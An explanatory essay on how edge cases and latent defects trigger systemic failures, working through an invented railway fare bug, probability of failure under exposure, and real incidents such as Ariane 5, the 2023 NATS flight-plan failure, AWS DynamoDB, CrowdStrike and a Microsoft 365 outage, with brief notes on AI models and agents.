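# How edge cases and rare failures bring down complex systems, including AI

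## Edge cases, triggers and systemic breakdowns

An edge case is a situation that a system rarely encounters and that its designers did not plan for or handled incorrectly. Most edge cases do little harm. For example, a web form rejects a surname with an apostrophe, and the user retypes it without one. But occasionally one stops a telephone network, a power grid or all of an airline's flights. Engineers have studied such breakdowns for decades, and the terms they use are older than today's AI systems.

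An invented example illustrates most of those terms. A railway company has ticket machines at 400 stations. When a passenger picks the next train, the machine sends a request to one of five servers, which all run the same program to calculate the fare. Fares depend partly on journey time, which the program calculates by subtracting the departure time from the arrival time. One night each autumn, the clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00. A train that leaves at 1:40 that night and runs for half an hour arrives at 1:10 by the station clock. The program gets a journey time of minus 30 minutes and crashes because it has no instructions for negative times.

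### Defect, trigger and spread

The faulty subtraction is a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until a particular condition occurs. It has been in the program since the company introduced its new fares in spring, and the program has given about two hundred million correct answers in that time. The trigger is the event that turns a latent defect into a failure. Here it is an ordinary purchase, the first ticket a passenger buys for the 1:40 train.

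*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the same sequence a little more finely, into faults, errors and failures. The subtraction is a fault, "dormant" until some input activates it. The minus thirty in the server's memory is an error, a wrong internal state. A failure occurs only when the service that users receive goes wrong, and many errors never cause one. If the 1:40 ran on a route with a flat fare, the program might never use the minus thirty, and nobody would notice. The paper describes most of the faults left in large software as "elusive", because they are activated by complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and which engineers struggle to reproduce.

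The ticket machine gets no reply, so it sends the same request to the second server, which crashes, then to the third. Within seconds all five are down. No station can sell a ticket for any train, and the platform gates, which check tickets against the same servers, stay shut. This is a systemic breakdown, a failure that stops most of a system, or other systems that depend on it, and not only the part where it began.

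Several ordinary features of the design made that possible. The four spare servers ran the same program as the first, so they did not protect against a defect in it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of several parts for one shared reason. The automatic resending then caused one crash after another. This was a cascade, a chain in which each failure makes further failures more likely. Finally, the gates could not work without the servers. If the machine had given up after one attempt, the same defect and trigger would have produced one restarted server and one annoyed passenger. Engineers would call that a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not.

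In *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise written with patient safety in mind, Cook argues that large systems always contain several latent failures, each too small to cause a catastrophe alone. He adds that reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier near misses. By his reasoning, calling either the subtraction or the passenger the "root cause" would be a mistake, because the breakdown needed all the contributing failures together. People disagree about how much weight the trigger deserves, and defining the terms doesn't resolve the disagreement.

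### Three meanings of "edge case"

The 1:40 train is an edge case in every sense engineers give the term. This makes it a convenient but slightly misleading example, because an edge case often fits only some of those senses.

In one sense, an edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) define it in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, a paper on self-driving cars. The situation is only relatively rare, since it comes up often enough to cause problems for a full fleet of cars, but the designers have not captured it in their requirements. Once they find it and deal with it, it stops being an edge case, so whether a situation qualifies depends on the state of the design as much as on how often the situation occurs.

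In an older, more literal usage, an edge is a value at the extreme of a range or on the boundary between two behaviours. A program that accepts ages from 0 to 120 has edges at 0 and 120. Such values can be common, as an age of 0 is in a maternity ward.

People also call something an edge case because nobody foresaw it. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of a one-off road sign and an icy road in a tropical climate. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a self-driving test car in Australia whose software estimated the distance to an animal by assuming its feet were on the ground. That assumption failed when the car encountered hopping kangaroos. Kangaroos are common in Australia and do not lie at the extreme of any range, but the engineers had not thought of them.

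A related term, "corner case", means a combination of individually normal conditions, such as ice on the road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian all at once. Koopman, Kane and Black count such a combination as an edge case only if it is rare and the conditions together have an effect that the system cannot handle without special design work.

The term "edge case" has so many meanings that it is easy to abuse. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, complains that public relations departments use it as a "deflection excuse" for embarrassing news stories. The excuse relies on the unstated assumption that a rare event is "no big deal for safety". Koopman disagrees, because a rare event with severe consequences still needs handling when lives depend on the system. He also counts a dangerous event that happens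 to hurt nobody as a safety problem, since similar events will eventually hurt someone as the number of trips grows.

Incidents with school buses show how hard it is to pin down what counts as an edge case. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a robotaxi approached a stopped school bus whose red lights and stop signs were on. According to *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), the car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who helps when the software cannot resolve a situation, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Three human drivers also passed the bus. A month later, Tech Brew (2026) reported that many robotaxi mishaps do not count as edge cases because they are relatively common, and gave the trouble Waymo's cars have around school buses as an example.

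Koopman instead defines an edge case, for a machine that learned to drive from data, as anything its training data lacked or under-represented, however common it may be on the street. By that definition, almost every driving mistake not caused by broken equipment is an edge case. Calling a mistake an edge case is then no excuse, because it admits that the training had a gap. It also explains little, because the label applies to nearly every mistake.

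The narrower definition of an edge case, a situation that is both rare and poorly prepared for, can be checked because someone can count how often the situation occurs. School buses stop on city streets every school day, so under this definition a self-driving car that mishandles them has an ordinary defect. A company that claims a situation is rare should provide the count.

### Exposure

A failure's rarity offers little protection when exposure is high, meaning many occasions (requests, flights, miles, hours) on which the failure could occur.

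Let p be the chance that any one occasion ends in failure. The chance that it goes well is 1 − p. If the occasions are independent, so that the outcome of one makes no difference to the chances on another, the chance that two in a row go well is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. The only alternative to "all go well" is "at least one fails", so

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

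Suppose one ticket request in a million crashes a server, these requests arrive at random through the year, and the railway company handles a million requests a day.

| Requests (n) | Time at a million a day | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about a minute and a half | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 14 minutes | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2.4 hours | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 days | 99.995% |

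A one-in-a-million failure has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million tries, not the certainty some people expect. The average is one failure, but some runs of a million tries have two or three and others have none. When p is small, the chance of no failures in n tries, (1 − p)^n, is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. That chance is about 37% when np is 1 and about one in 22,000 when np is 10.

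So the same defect is very unlikely to appear in a trial of ten thousand requests but nearly certain to appear within two weeks of full service, even though the program hasn't changed. This is one reason testing misses such defects. Koopman partly attributes the recent run of robotaxi trouble to this effect, because more vehicles driving more miles in more cities meet more edge cases.

The p in the formula can also be the combined probability of many conditions. A thousand different conditions, each with a chance of one in a billion, add up to about one in a million. *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes driving this way, with a practically endless supply of odd situations that are each very rare but together frequent. If that is right, fixing them one at a time lowers the total probability only slowly.

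### When occasions are not independent

The formula holds only if failures are independent, and many real failures clearly are not. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that copies of a program contain identical defects, and that the outside events that trigger these defects often reach a whole fleet at once. Their examples are storms and floods, clock changes, unfamiliar Halloween costumes, and coordinated attacks on a security hole.

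The railway's defect is of this kind. Suppose 365 passengers a year buy a ticket for a train that runs through the repeated hour. That is one in a million of the year's 365 million requests, so the formula gives a 63% chance of trouble on any given day. The average rate is correct but useless as a forecast, because the chance is zero on 364 days and 100% on the remaining one.

Dependence between failures can make them rarer but larger. Suppose a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they instead arrive in a thousand batches of a thousand, and each batch fails or succeeds as a whole, that chance falls to about 0.1%, but when a failure does come, a thousand requests fail together. The expected number of failed requests is one in both cases. With batches, a long record without failures is therefore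 to be expected, and it is poor evidence of how large a future failure may be.

Failures with a shared cause undermine backups most. If two servers each fail independently on one day in a thousand, both are down on one day in a million. But if they fail together because they run the same faulty program, both are down on one day in a thousand, and the second server adds no protection.

Companies that plan to fix problems as they appear assume that losses will stay small between a defect's first appearance and its repair. Koopman, Kane and Black observe that correlated events can break that assumption, since the defect may first appear everywhere at once. Correlated events can also cause a shortage of the people who are supposed to step in. Koopman gives the example of a power cut that leaves a large number of robotaxis needing a remote assistant in the same few minutes.

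### Models, training, evaluation, deployment and agents

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it by starting with a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing them little by little over billions or trillions of examples until the outputs fit the developers' goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, distinguishes pre-training, which gives the model a broad base of information, from post-training, which refines it with further examples and with rewards for good outputs. If the railway company put a language model behind its help desk, and the model gave wrong advice about the night of the clock change, engineers would probably find no single line to correct, like the faulty subtraction, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour by hand.

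Passengers would use an AI system, which joins one or more models to other components, such as a chat window, a web search or a filter that blocks harmful content. Deployment means putting that system to work on real requests. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a system can do and how it goes wrong, before or after deployment. Under the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evaluation may include a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Results from before deployment do not reliably predict performance afterwards.

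The 2026 edition notes that language models sometimes produce inconsistent outputs from identical inputs. The fare program crashes every time on the 1:40 train and never on the 1:40 of the night before, but a language model may answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. In the arithmetic of exposure, even one fixed question can therefore have its own probability of failure, p.

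A systemic breakdown, in the sense of the ticket machines, is narrower and more mechanical than the "systemic risks" described in the 2026 edition and the European Union's AI Act. The 2026 edition uses the term for risks that follow from the widespread use of AI across society, such as effects on employment, while the AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents work with little or no human oversight and may, for example, create files, act on the web and delegate work to other agents. The railway's agent might look up a stranded passenger's booking, cancel it, buy a new ticket and send a refund.

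Every step an agent takes is an occasion for error. If it takes 200 steps per passenger and gets one step in ten thousand wrong, the formula gives at least one wrong step in about 2% of its tasks. The per-step error rate holds only until the first mistake, because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that has cancelled the wrong booking goes on to buy the wrong ticket and refund the wrong person.

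## How a rare condition sets off a hidden defect

The invented ticket machines crashed because a calculation produced a number that nobody had planned for. A similar number destroyed a real rocket in 1996. Official reports on that accident, a British air traffic control failure in 2023 and an Amazon outage in 2025 are detailed enough for readers to trace a latent defect from the designers' assumption to the moment the code failed. The rocket's failure was triggered by a value too large for its format, the air traffic control failure by a place name with two meanings in a flight plan, and the Amazon outage by an unlucky order of events.

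### A value out of range

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 took off from Kourou on its first flight. Less than 40 seconds after engine ignition it swerved, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began when an onboard computer converted a number from one format to another.

The rocket tracked its direction with an inertial reference system, a unit that measures movement and calculates speeds and angles. Before launch, software aligns this unit by working out which way is down and which way is north. The method assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On earlier Ariane models, engineers let the alignment software keep running into the flight in case someone halted the countdown in its last seconds, because a fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more and could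 use up a short launch window. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to alter software that worked.

The alignment software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It stored this as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which holds whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If the value is too large for that range, the conversion fails and the processor signals an error.

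The designers had found seven variables at risk of such an error and added protection for four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. Nobody checked the reasoning against the new trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

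At 36.7 seconds after ignition, the value no longer fitted. On any error, the software was set to report the failure, store the details and shut down the processor. The backup unit, which ran the same software on the same hardware, shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer treated the active unit's last output, which was diagnostic data, as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The airflow then tore the rocket apart. By the Board's timings, the alignment software would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

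The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought the failed conversion would not have destroyed the rocket without the rule that shut the unit down. The unit could otherwise have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's orientation. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to an identical backup helps when a part breaks at random, but here, as with the ticket servers, both units had the same defect.

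This trigger was rare only in the history of Ariane 4. Any Ariane 5 with the same software and a similar trajectory would have met it, so one realistic test would have exposed the defect. The Board concluded that feeding simulated flight data into the unit on the ground would have done so. The project ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the two real units. An earlier plan had included the real units, but the team dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered them fully tested already.

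### An ambiguous input

A defect at NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, stayed hidden for much longer. Its program FPRSA-R, which prepares flight plans for the controllers' screens, went into use in September 2018. It processed more than 15 million plans without causing delays before it failed on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday.

The program extracts the part of each route that lies in UK airspace. A route is a list of waypoints, which are named points on the map. For each flight, the program receives the route the airline filed and a longer version with waypoints added by Eurocontrol, the body that distributes flight plans in Europe. The program finds the UK entry and exit points in the longer list, then looks for the same names in the filed route. This works if each name refers to the same place in both lists.

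At 8:32 that morning the program received the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS reconstructed what it did:

1. In the longer list, it identified the entry point as APSOV and the exit point as SITET.
2. It searched the filed route from the beginning and found APSOV.
3. It searched the filed route backwards from the end for SITET, which wasn't there. Airlines do not have to list the exit point, so the program had an instruction for this case, which was to try the next waypoint after the exit.
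4. The next waypoint, ETRAT, wasn't in the filed route either.
5. The one after that was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The program found DVL in the filed route, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

The plan now appeared to describe an aircraft that left the UK before it arrived. The program could not extract a UK section from the plan, so it raised a critical exception, the error it uses when it has no other way to proceed. It then went into maintenance mode, which stopped it from passing wrong data to controllers.

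The backup took over, read the same plan and stopped in the same way. It had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, but ran identical software. Both systems were out of action less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), carried out by an independent panel for the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed that the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the main system. It added that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults, as on Ariane 5.

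Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. The bad plan stayed at the front of a queue because the system removed a plan only once it had been processed. Each time engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, it received the same plan and stopped again. They could not tell from the first log entries which plan was responsible. More than four hours passed before they called the manufacturer, which estimates that it found a solution within half an hour. The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

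NATS thinks this failure would have been extremely difficult to foresee, because six conditions had to hold at once. The route needed two waypoints with the same name, both outside the UK and on opposite sides of it, with one of them close to the exit point. The filed route had to include the earlier waypoint but omit both the later one and the exit point. NATS is surely right that nobody can test every such combination.

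However, the designers had already thought of duplicate names. The design guide that NATS gave the manufacturer covered them, but the manufacturer missed that logic when it wrote the code. With it, the program would have ignored a matching name that came before the aircraft reached UK airspace. NATS says the steps in the guide had never all become formal requirements, and its tests checked the overall result instead of each step. The CAA panel had expected both companies to check that the code did what the guide described. The panel's argument seems better, because a tester only had to try one rule from the guide and did not have to guess the six conditions. Shared names were not rare either, since the panel cites an estimate of more than 3,000 such waypoints worldwide.

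### An unlucky timing

The Ariane conversion and the flight plan search fail every time they get the input that triggers the defect. A timing defect is harder to catch because the same steps nearly always work and fail only when they happen in a particular order.

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its Northern Virginia region. Programs find such a service through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company keeps those addresses up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines and the share of traffic each should get. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, write the plans into the address records, so that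 updates can continue if one copy has trouble.

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The designers assumed this would still be true when the Enactor finished, which was reasonable as long as the job was quick. That night, one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to retry several updates. The plan numbers in the table below are invented.

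| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's regional address record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than the last plan, then starts | Not yet involved | Plan 9 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying updates to other records | Starts on plan 50, the newest | Plan 9 |
| 3 | Still retrying | Finishes writing plan 50 everywhere | Plan 50 |
| 4 | Reaches this record and writes plan 10 over plan 50 | Begins deleting very old plans | Plan 10 |
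| 5 | | Deletes plan 10 | Empty |
| 6 | Cannot apply any later plan | Cannot apply any later plan | Empty until engineers repair it |

Programmers call this a race condition, a defect in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. Apart from the delay, both Enactors worked as usual. The check was correct when the slow Enactor made it, and deleting very old plans is normally safe because nothing uses them. A second check, in the same indivisible step as the write, would have stopped the slow Enactor from writing plan 10.

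Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. Other AWS services had problems until the afternoon, partly because of a self-sustaining overload. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition and add protections against wrong plans before turning them back on.

Some programmers were dissatisfied with this account. Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that AWS explained at length how the record became empty but hardly explained why an empty record was fatal. The summary has one sentence on why, which refers to an "inconsistent state" that blocked further updates, and an hour-long AWS conference talk on the outage spent twelve seconds on it.

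According to the article, an update program should read the record's current value, save it in case it needs to go back, and write the new value. None of these steps requires the old value to point to anything, so the next plan should have quickly repaired the record. Instead, all the Enactors stopped. If that description is right, someone could have caused the same outage without a race by deleting the record by hand.

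This is a good objection, and it changes what needs fixing. There were apparently two defects, one that emptied the record and another that stopped the Enactors from refilling it. AWS called the first, a race, the root cause and promised to fix it, but its summary does not describe a repair for the second. The second defect turned a brief interruption into one that only people could end. However, Computer Enhance is reasoning from public descriptions without the code, and AWS's engineers may have had a reason for the behaviour that neither the summary nor the talk explains.

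### How typical these cases are

Accidents become famous partly because they are strange, so three of them can't show how large systems usually break. For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the public databases where users report problems. The failures dated from 2010 or later and occurred in five widely used open-source systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Two people separately examined each failure, using the reports, discussions, logs and source code, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

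Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. The researchers were most interested in these failures because all five systems were designed to survive the loss of individual machines.

In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the system detected an error it could have survived but handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the less serious failures. The initial error could be almost anything, such as a broken disk or a bad setting, but the code meant to handle it made the problem much worse.

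| What was wrong with the error handling | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
| It shut the system down for a much wider range of errors than intended | 8% |
| It was unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| It was wrong in a way that running each line once would have revealed | 23% |
| It contained a complex mistake | 34% |

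Some of these mistakes were very simple. In HDFS, a storage machine has to register with a central machine when it starts. The code was supposed to shut the storage machine down only if the two were running incompatible versions, but it did so after any error. A brief glitch in the central machine therefore took down every storage machine in the cluster. In MapReduce, an unfinished error handler disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines.

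Ariane 5 and FPRSA-R follow this pattern closely. In both, the software detected the error and stopped, even though the problem was limited to one unneeded calculation or one flight plan. DynamoDB fits too if Computer Enhance is right about the second defect. Stopping was easier to defend for FPRSA-R than for the rocket, which needed its guidance system continuously in flight. Airports could wait for flight data, wrong data could have misled controllers, and the software could not tell whether only one plan was affected.

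FPRSA-R's trigger looks less typical. It failed on the contents of one flight plan, whereas none of the 198 failures depended on particular contents in users' data. Yuan and colleagues mostly found unlucky combinations of ordinary events, such as starting a service, writing a file and losing contact with a machine. About 77% of the failures needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one. Storage systems usually save data without interpreting it, which may explain part of the contrast with air traffic control.

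Timing defects like Amazon's were a minority. Of the failures, 74% happened whenever the right events occurred in the right order. The other 51 also depended on timing. In 27 of those, the failure depended on when an outside event, which a tester can control, occurred relative to a step inside the program. Only 20 came from the hardest kind of timing defect, in which parts of one program running at the same time interfered with each other.

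If we treat the 48 catastrophic failures as a simple random sample, the 92% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. Almost half of the 48 came from one system, HBase. The sample also leaves out errors that the systems handled properly, because those caused no failure to report. So the study shows that catastrophic failures usually involved bad error handling, but it doesn't measure how common bad error handling is.

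Yuan and colleagues cite an older study that found a similar pattern, with lower percentages. In IBM's MVS operating system between 1986 and 1989, faulty error recovery caused 21% of all failures and 36% of the high-impact ones. They could not see the internal records of large internet companies, but they found similar mistakes in public accounts of a Facebook outage and of an earlier AWS outage in 2011. In the AWS outage, machines that could not find storage space kept searching for it, which added to the traffic that had caused the problem.

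### Finding latent defects before they fail

Because so many catastrophic failures pass through error-handling code, it is an obvious place to look for defects. Ordinary testing rarely reaches this code, because the error has to occur first. Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to construct a situation that makes it run. By their count, this would have caught the 23% of catastrophic failures in which running each line once was enough to expose the defect.

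They also wrote a program, Aspirator, to find the simplest mistakes without running the code. It looks for error handlers that are empty, are unfinished or shut everything down too readily. It would have caught 33% of the catastrophic failures in the sample's four Java systems. They then tried it on nine systems in use at the time, most of which already had good automatic checkers. It took less than 15 seconds per system.

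| Aspirator's results on nine systems | Number |
|---|---|
| Error-handling blocks examined | 36,745 |
| Bugs that could lead to a failure | 121 |
| Bad practices with unclear consequences | 379 |
| False alarms | 115 |

The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Some developers welcomed the reports, while one saw no reason to handle every error. Comments in the code suggest how such gaps arise. One empty handler contained the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." When the researchers ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five more empty handlers.

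About a third of the catastrophic failures would have escaped both methods, because the programmers had not anticipated the situation. In one, a computer with faulty memory read files from HDFS and wrongly identified nearly all of them as damaged. It reported this to the central machine, which then marked the good copies as permanently corrupt, so every user lost access to them. The error handling worked for the ordinary case of one damaged file, so a test of each line would have passed.

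Tests of error handling can also pass because the specification is wrong. The Ariane unit shut down after an error, as specified, so a tester who checked the code against the requirements would have found no fault. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether the unit should shut down at that point in the flight, and what the second unit would do with the same number.

Another approach, often called fuzzing, is to run a program on huge numbers of random or semi-random inputs and see whether it crashes. It suits programs that read complicated data, and the tests of FPRSA-R were similar, using large volumes of historical and simulated flight plans. But random inputs are a slow way to find a rare combination. Suppose one plan in 15 million meets the six conditions. By the formula for exposure, testers would need about 45 million random plans for a 95% chance of finding at least one. After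 its repair, FPRSA-R processed four hours of plans, roughly 3,200 at the usual busy rate, in about nine minutes. At that speed, 45 million plans would take one machine about three months.

Replaying old plans would not have exposed the defect, no matter how fast it was done, because no earlier plan had combined all six conditions. A tester could do much better by generating routes that use shared waypoint names, but would first have to suspect that names might be a problem.

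Testing Ariane 5's conversion with random numbers would have broken it almost at once. The designers would have learned little from this, because they already knew that a large enough number would break it. They wrongly believed that such a number could not occur in flight, and only realistic flight data could have corrected that belief.

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, for example by disconnecting a machine or making a disk return errors, and watching how the rest of the system responds. Yuan and colleagues recommend more fault injection because 24% of the failures they studied involved losing contact with a machine, but they did not measure how many defects it finds. Hadoop's developers already had their own tool for injecting errors, and it probably missed the Hadoop failures in the sample.

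The likely reason is that an injected error does harm only if the system is already in a particular state. Reaching that state can take several events in a certain order, and 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. The researchers therefore doubt that injecting errors from the outside will find many of the remaining defects. Timing defects are even harder to catch, because adding a single line of logging code can make the failure disappear. To reproduce some of them, the team had to insert pauses into the code.

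Fault injection might have exposed the defect behind the DynamoDB outage without reproducing the race that triggered it. Reproducing the race would have meant delaying one Enactor by just the right amount while another finished and cleaned up. If Computer Enhance's account is correct, testers could instead have deleted the address record in a test copy of the system and checked whether the next plan restored it.

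## How a local failure spreads through a system

A misread flight plan or an empty address record is a small failure, but it becomes a systemic breakdown when it spreads to parts that were still working. Those parts may be copies with the same defect, or they may take over the failed part's work and become overloaded. The overload may then sustain itself, and an automatic safeguard may make everything worse. A faulty security update in July 2024 spread only through identical copies. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 involved shifted load, a persistent overload and safeguards that backfired.

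### Identical copies meet the same trigger

On 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed at airlines, hospitals, banks and many other organisations. All of them ran Falcon, a CrowdStrike security program that watches for signs of an attack. Falcon works deep inside the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of rules that describe new kinds of attack.

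CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch introduced in February 2024, when the company added a type of rule with 21 fields but the code that filled them supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never read a 21st value. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in that field. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it went past the end of the list into memory it should not have accessed and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the new file because the checker was also written for 21 values.

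CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then many computers were crashing every time they restarted, often before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them one at a time in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand.

For a failure to spread this way, the copies must share a defect and meet the trigger before anyone can react. They do not have to be connected. A crash in Tokyo did not make a crash in London more likely, so this was a common-cause failure and not a cascade. A spare Windows computer running Falcon gave no protection, and neither did the backup in the British flight plan system. Macs and Linux machines did not get the file and kept working.

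### Load moves from failed parts to working ones

Microsoft 365 is a set of online office services, including Exchange Online for email and Teams for chat and meetings. Connections to many of these services pass through gateway servers, which forward them. On 12 November 2026, most of the gateway servers in North America stopped responding, and the trouble spread worldwide. Some hospitals in Britain cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

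The latent defect came from a fix that Microsoft wrote for the gateway servers and began to install in July. It caused lock contention, which iTnews explains as many tasks queuing for the same shared resource, so that work stalls. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, probably because more tasks could compete at once. Under heavy load, the waiting connections used up a server's processor time and memory until it froze.

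The fix ran for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic and peak demand in North America. It describes this combination as within normal operating limits.

According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out. At 01:07 UTC, about 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic automatically switched to the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, which would have done no harm by itself. Microsoft first attributed the loss to an unrelated issue the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

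Then American offices reached their busiest hours. Some servers froze, and Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to working servers. The extra load froze more servers. In less than two hours, over 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft first gave that figure for the whole gateway and later for North America.

Spare capacity can run out quickly as servers fail. Suppose 100 servers evenly share a load that 80 could just carry, so each runs at 80% of its capacity. If 14 go offline, the remaining 86 run at 93%. If six more fail, the remaining 80 run at 100%. One more failure overloads all 79 that are left. If overloaded servers fail, each failure raises the load on the rest, which reaches 160% of capacity when 50 are left.

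With all 100 servers working, 21 would have had to fail to reach that point. The 14 offline servers had used up two thirds of that margin, and users would probably not have noticed.

A failure spreads this way only when the failed part's work moves to other parts that lack the capacity for it. A defect like Microsoft's makes a shortage of capacity more likely, because a server that freezes below full load can handle less than its owners think. Suppose the servers in the example freeze above 90% load, and Teams accounts for 5 of the 80 units of load.

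| Situation | Working servers | Load | Load per server | Above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peak | 100 | 75 | 75% | No |
| Teams traffic added | 100 | 80 | 80% | No |
| 14 servers offline | 86 | 75 | 87% | No |
| Both | 86 | 80 | 93% | Yes |

The servers can handle either change alone, but the two together put all 86 over the limit at once, without any server breaking first. Microsoft describes a more gradual failure that spread from server to server, presumably because real servers differ in their load and number of cores.

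### An overload keeps itself going

Overloads often end when demand falls or the broken part returns, but some persist. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes "metastable failures", in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state that continues after the trigger has gone. The system stays busy but completes very little useful work, because a "sustaining effect" creates extra work or makes the system less efficient.

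Repeated requests are a common sustaining effect. Suppose the 100 servers from the earlier example are all working with a load of 80, and apps resend a request once if they get no answer within ten seconds. A network fault then blocks all answers for a minute, so the apps send every request twice and the load rises to 160. When the network recovers, the servers can handle only 100 units. Queues grow, most answers arrive after the ten seconds are up, and the apps keep sending every request twice. The servers spend much of their time on answers that nobody is waiting for.

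To get out of this state, operators have to cut new requests below 50, because 50 requests sent twice make 100. The same system was handling 80 a few minutes earlier. At loads below 50, the system would recover from the network fault by itself. Between 50 and 100, it works well until something disturbs it, a condition Bronson and colleagues call "vulnerable". They point out that many companies choose to run in this range because it wastes less capacity.

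A metastable failure requires a system already in the vulnerable range, a trigger large enough to overload it, and a sustaining effect. It also requires users or programs that keep sending requests when the service is slow, because the overload would fade if they stopped.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. Repeated requests helped sustain more than half of them. The outages lasted from an hour and a half to just over three days, and the most common range was 4 to 10 hours, at about 35%. The 22 cases can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers went looking for them and many companies publish no reports. The paper's count for AWS is more informative because it includes the total number of major outages. At least 4 of the company's 15 major outages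 over a decade were metastable. That count predates the 2025 DynamoDB outage, which also left an overload that outlasted its cause.

Microsoft's engineers had the same problem in November 2026. When they restarted frozen servers, the waiting traffic overloaded them and they froze again. In the invented example, if only 20 of the 100 servers work and the traffic still needs 80, each one faces four times the load it can carry. Restarting one more only reduces that to 3.8 times, so operators have to hold traffic back or return a large number of servers together.

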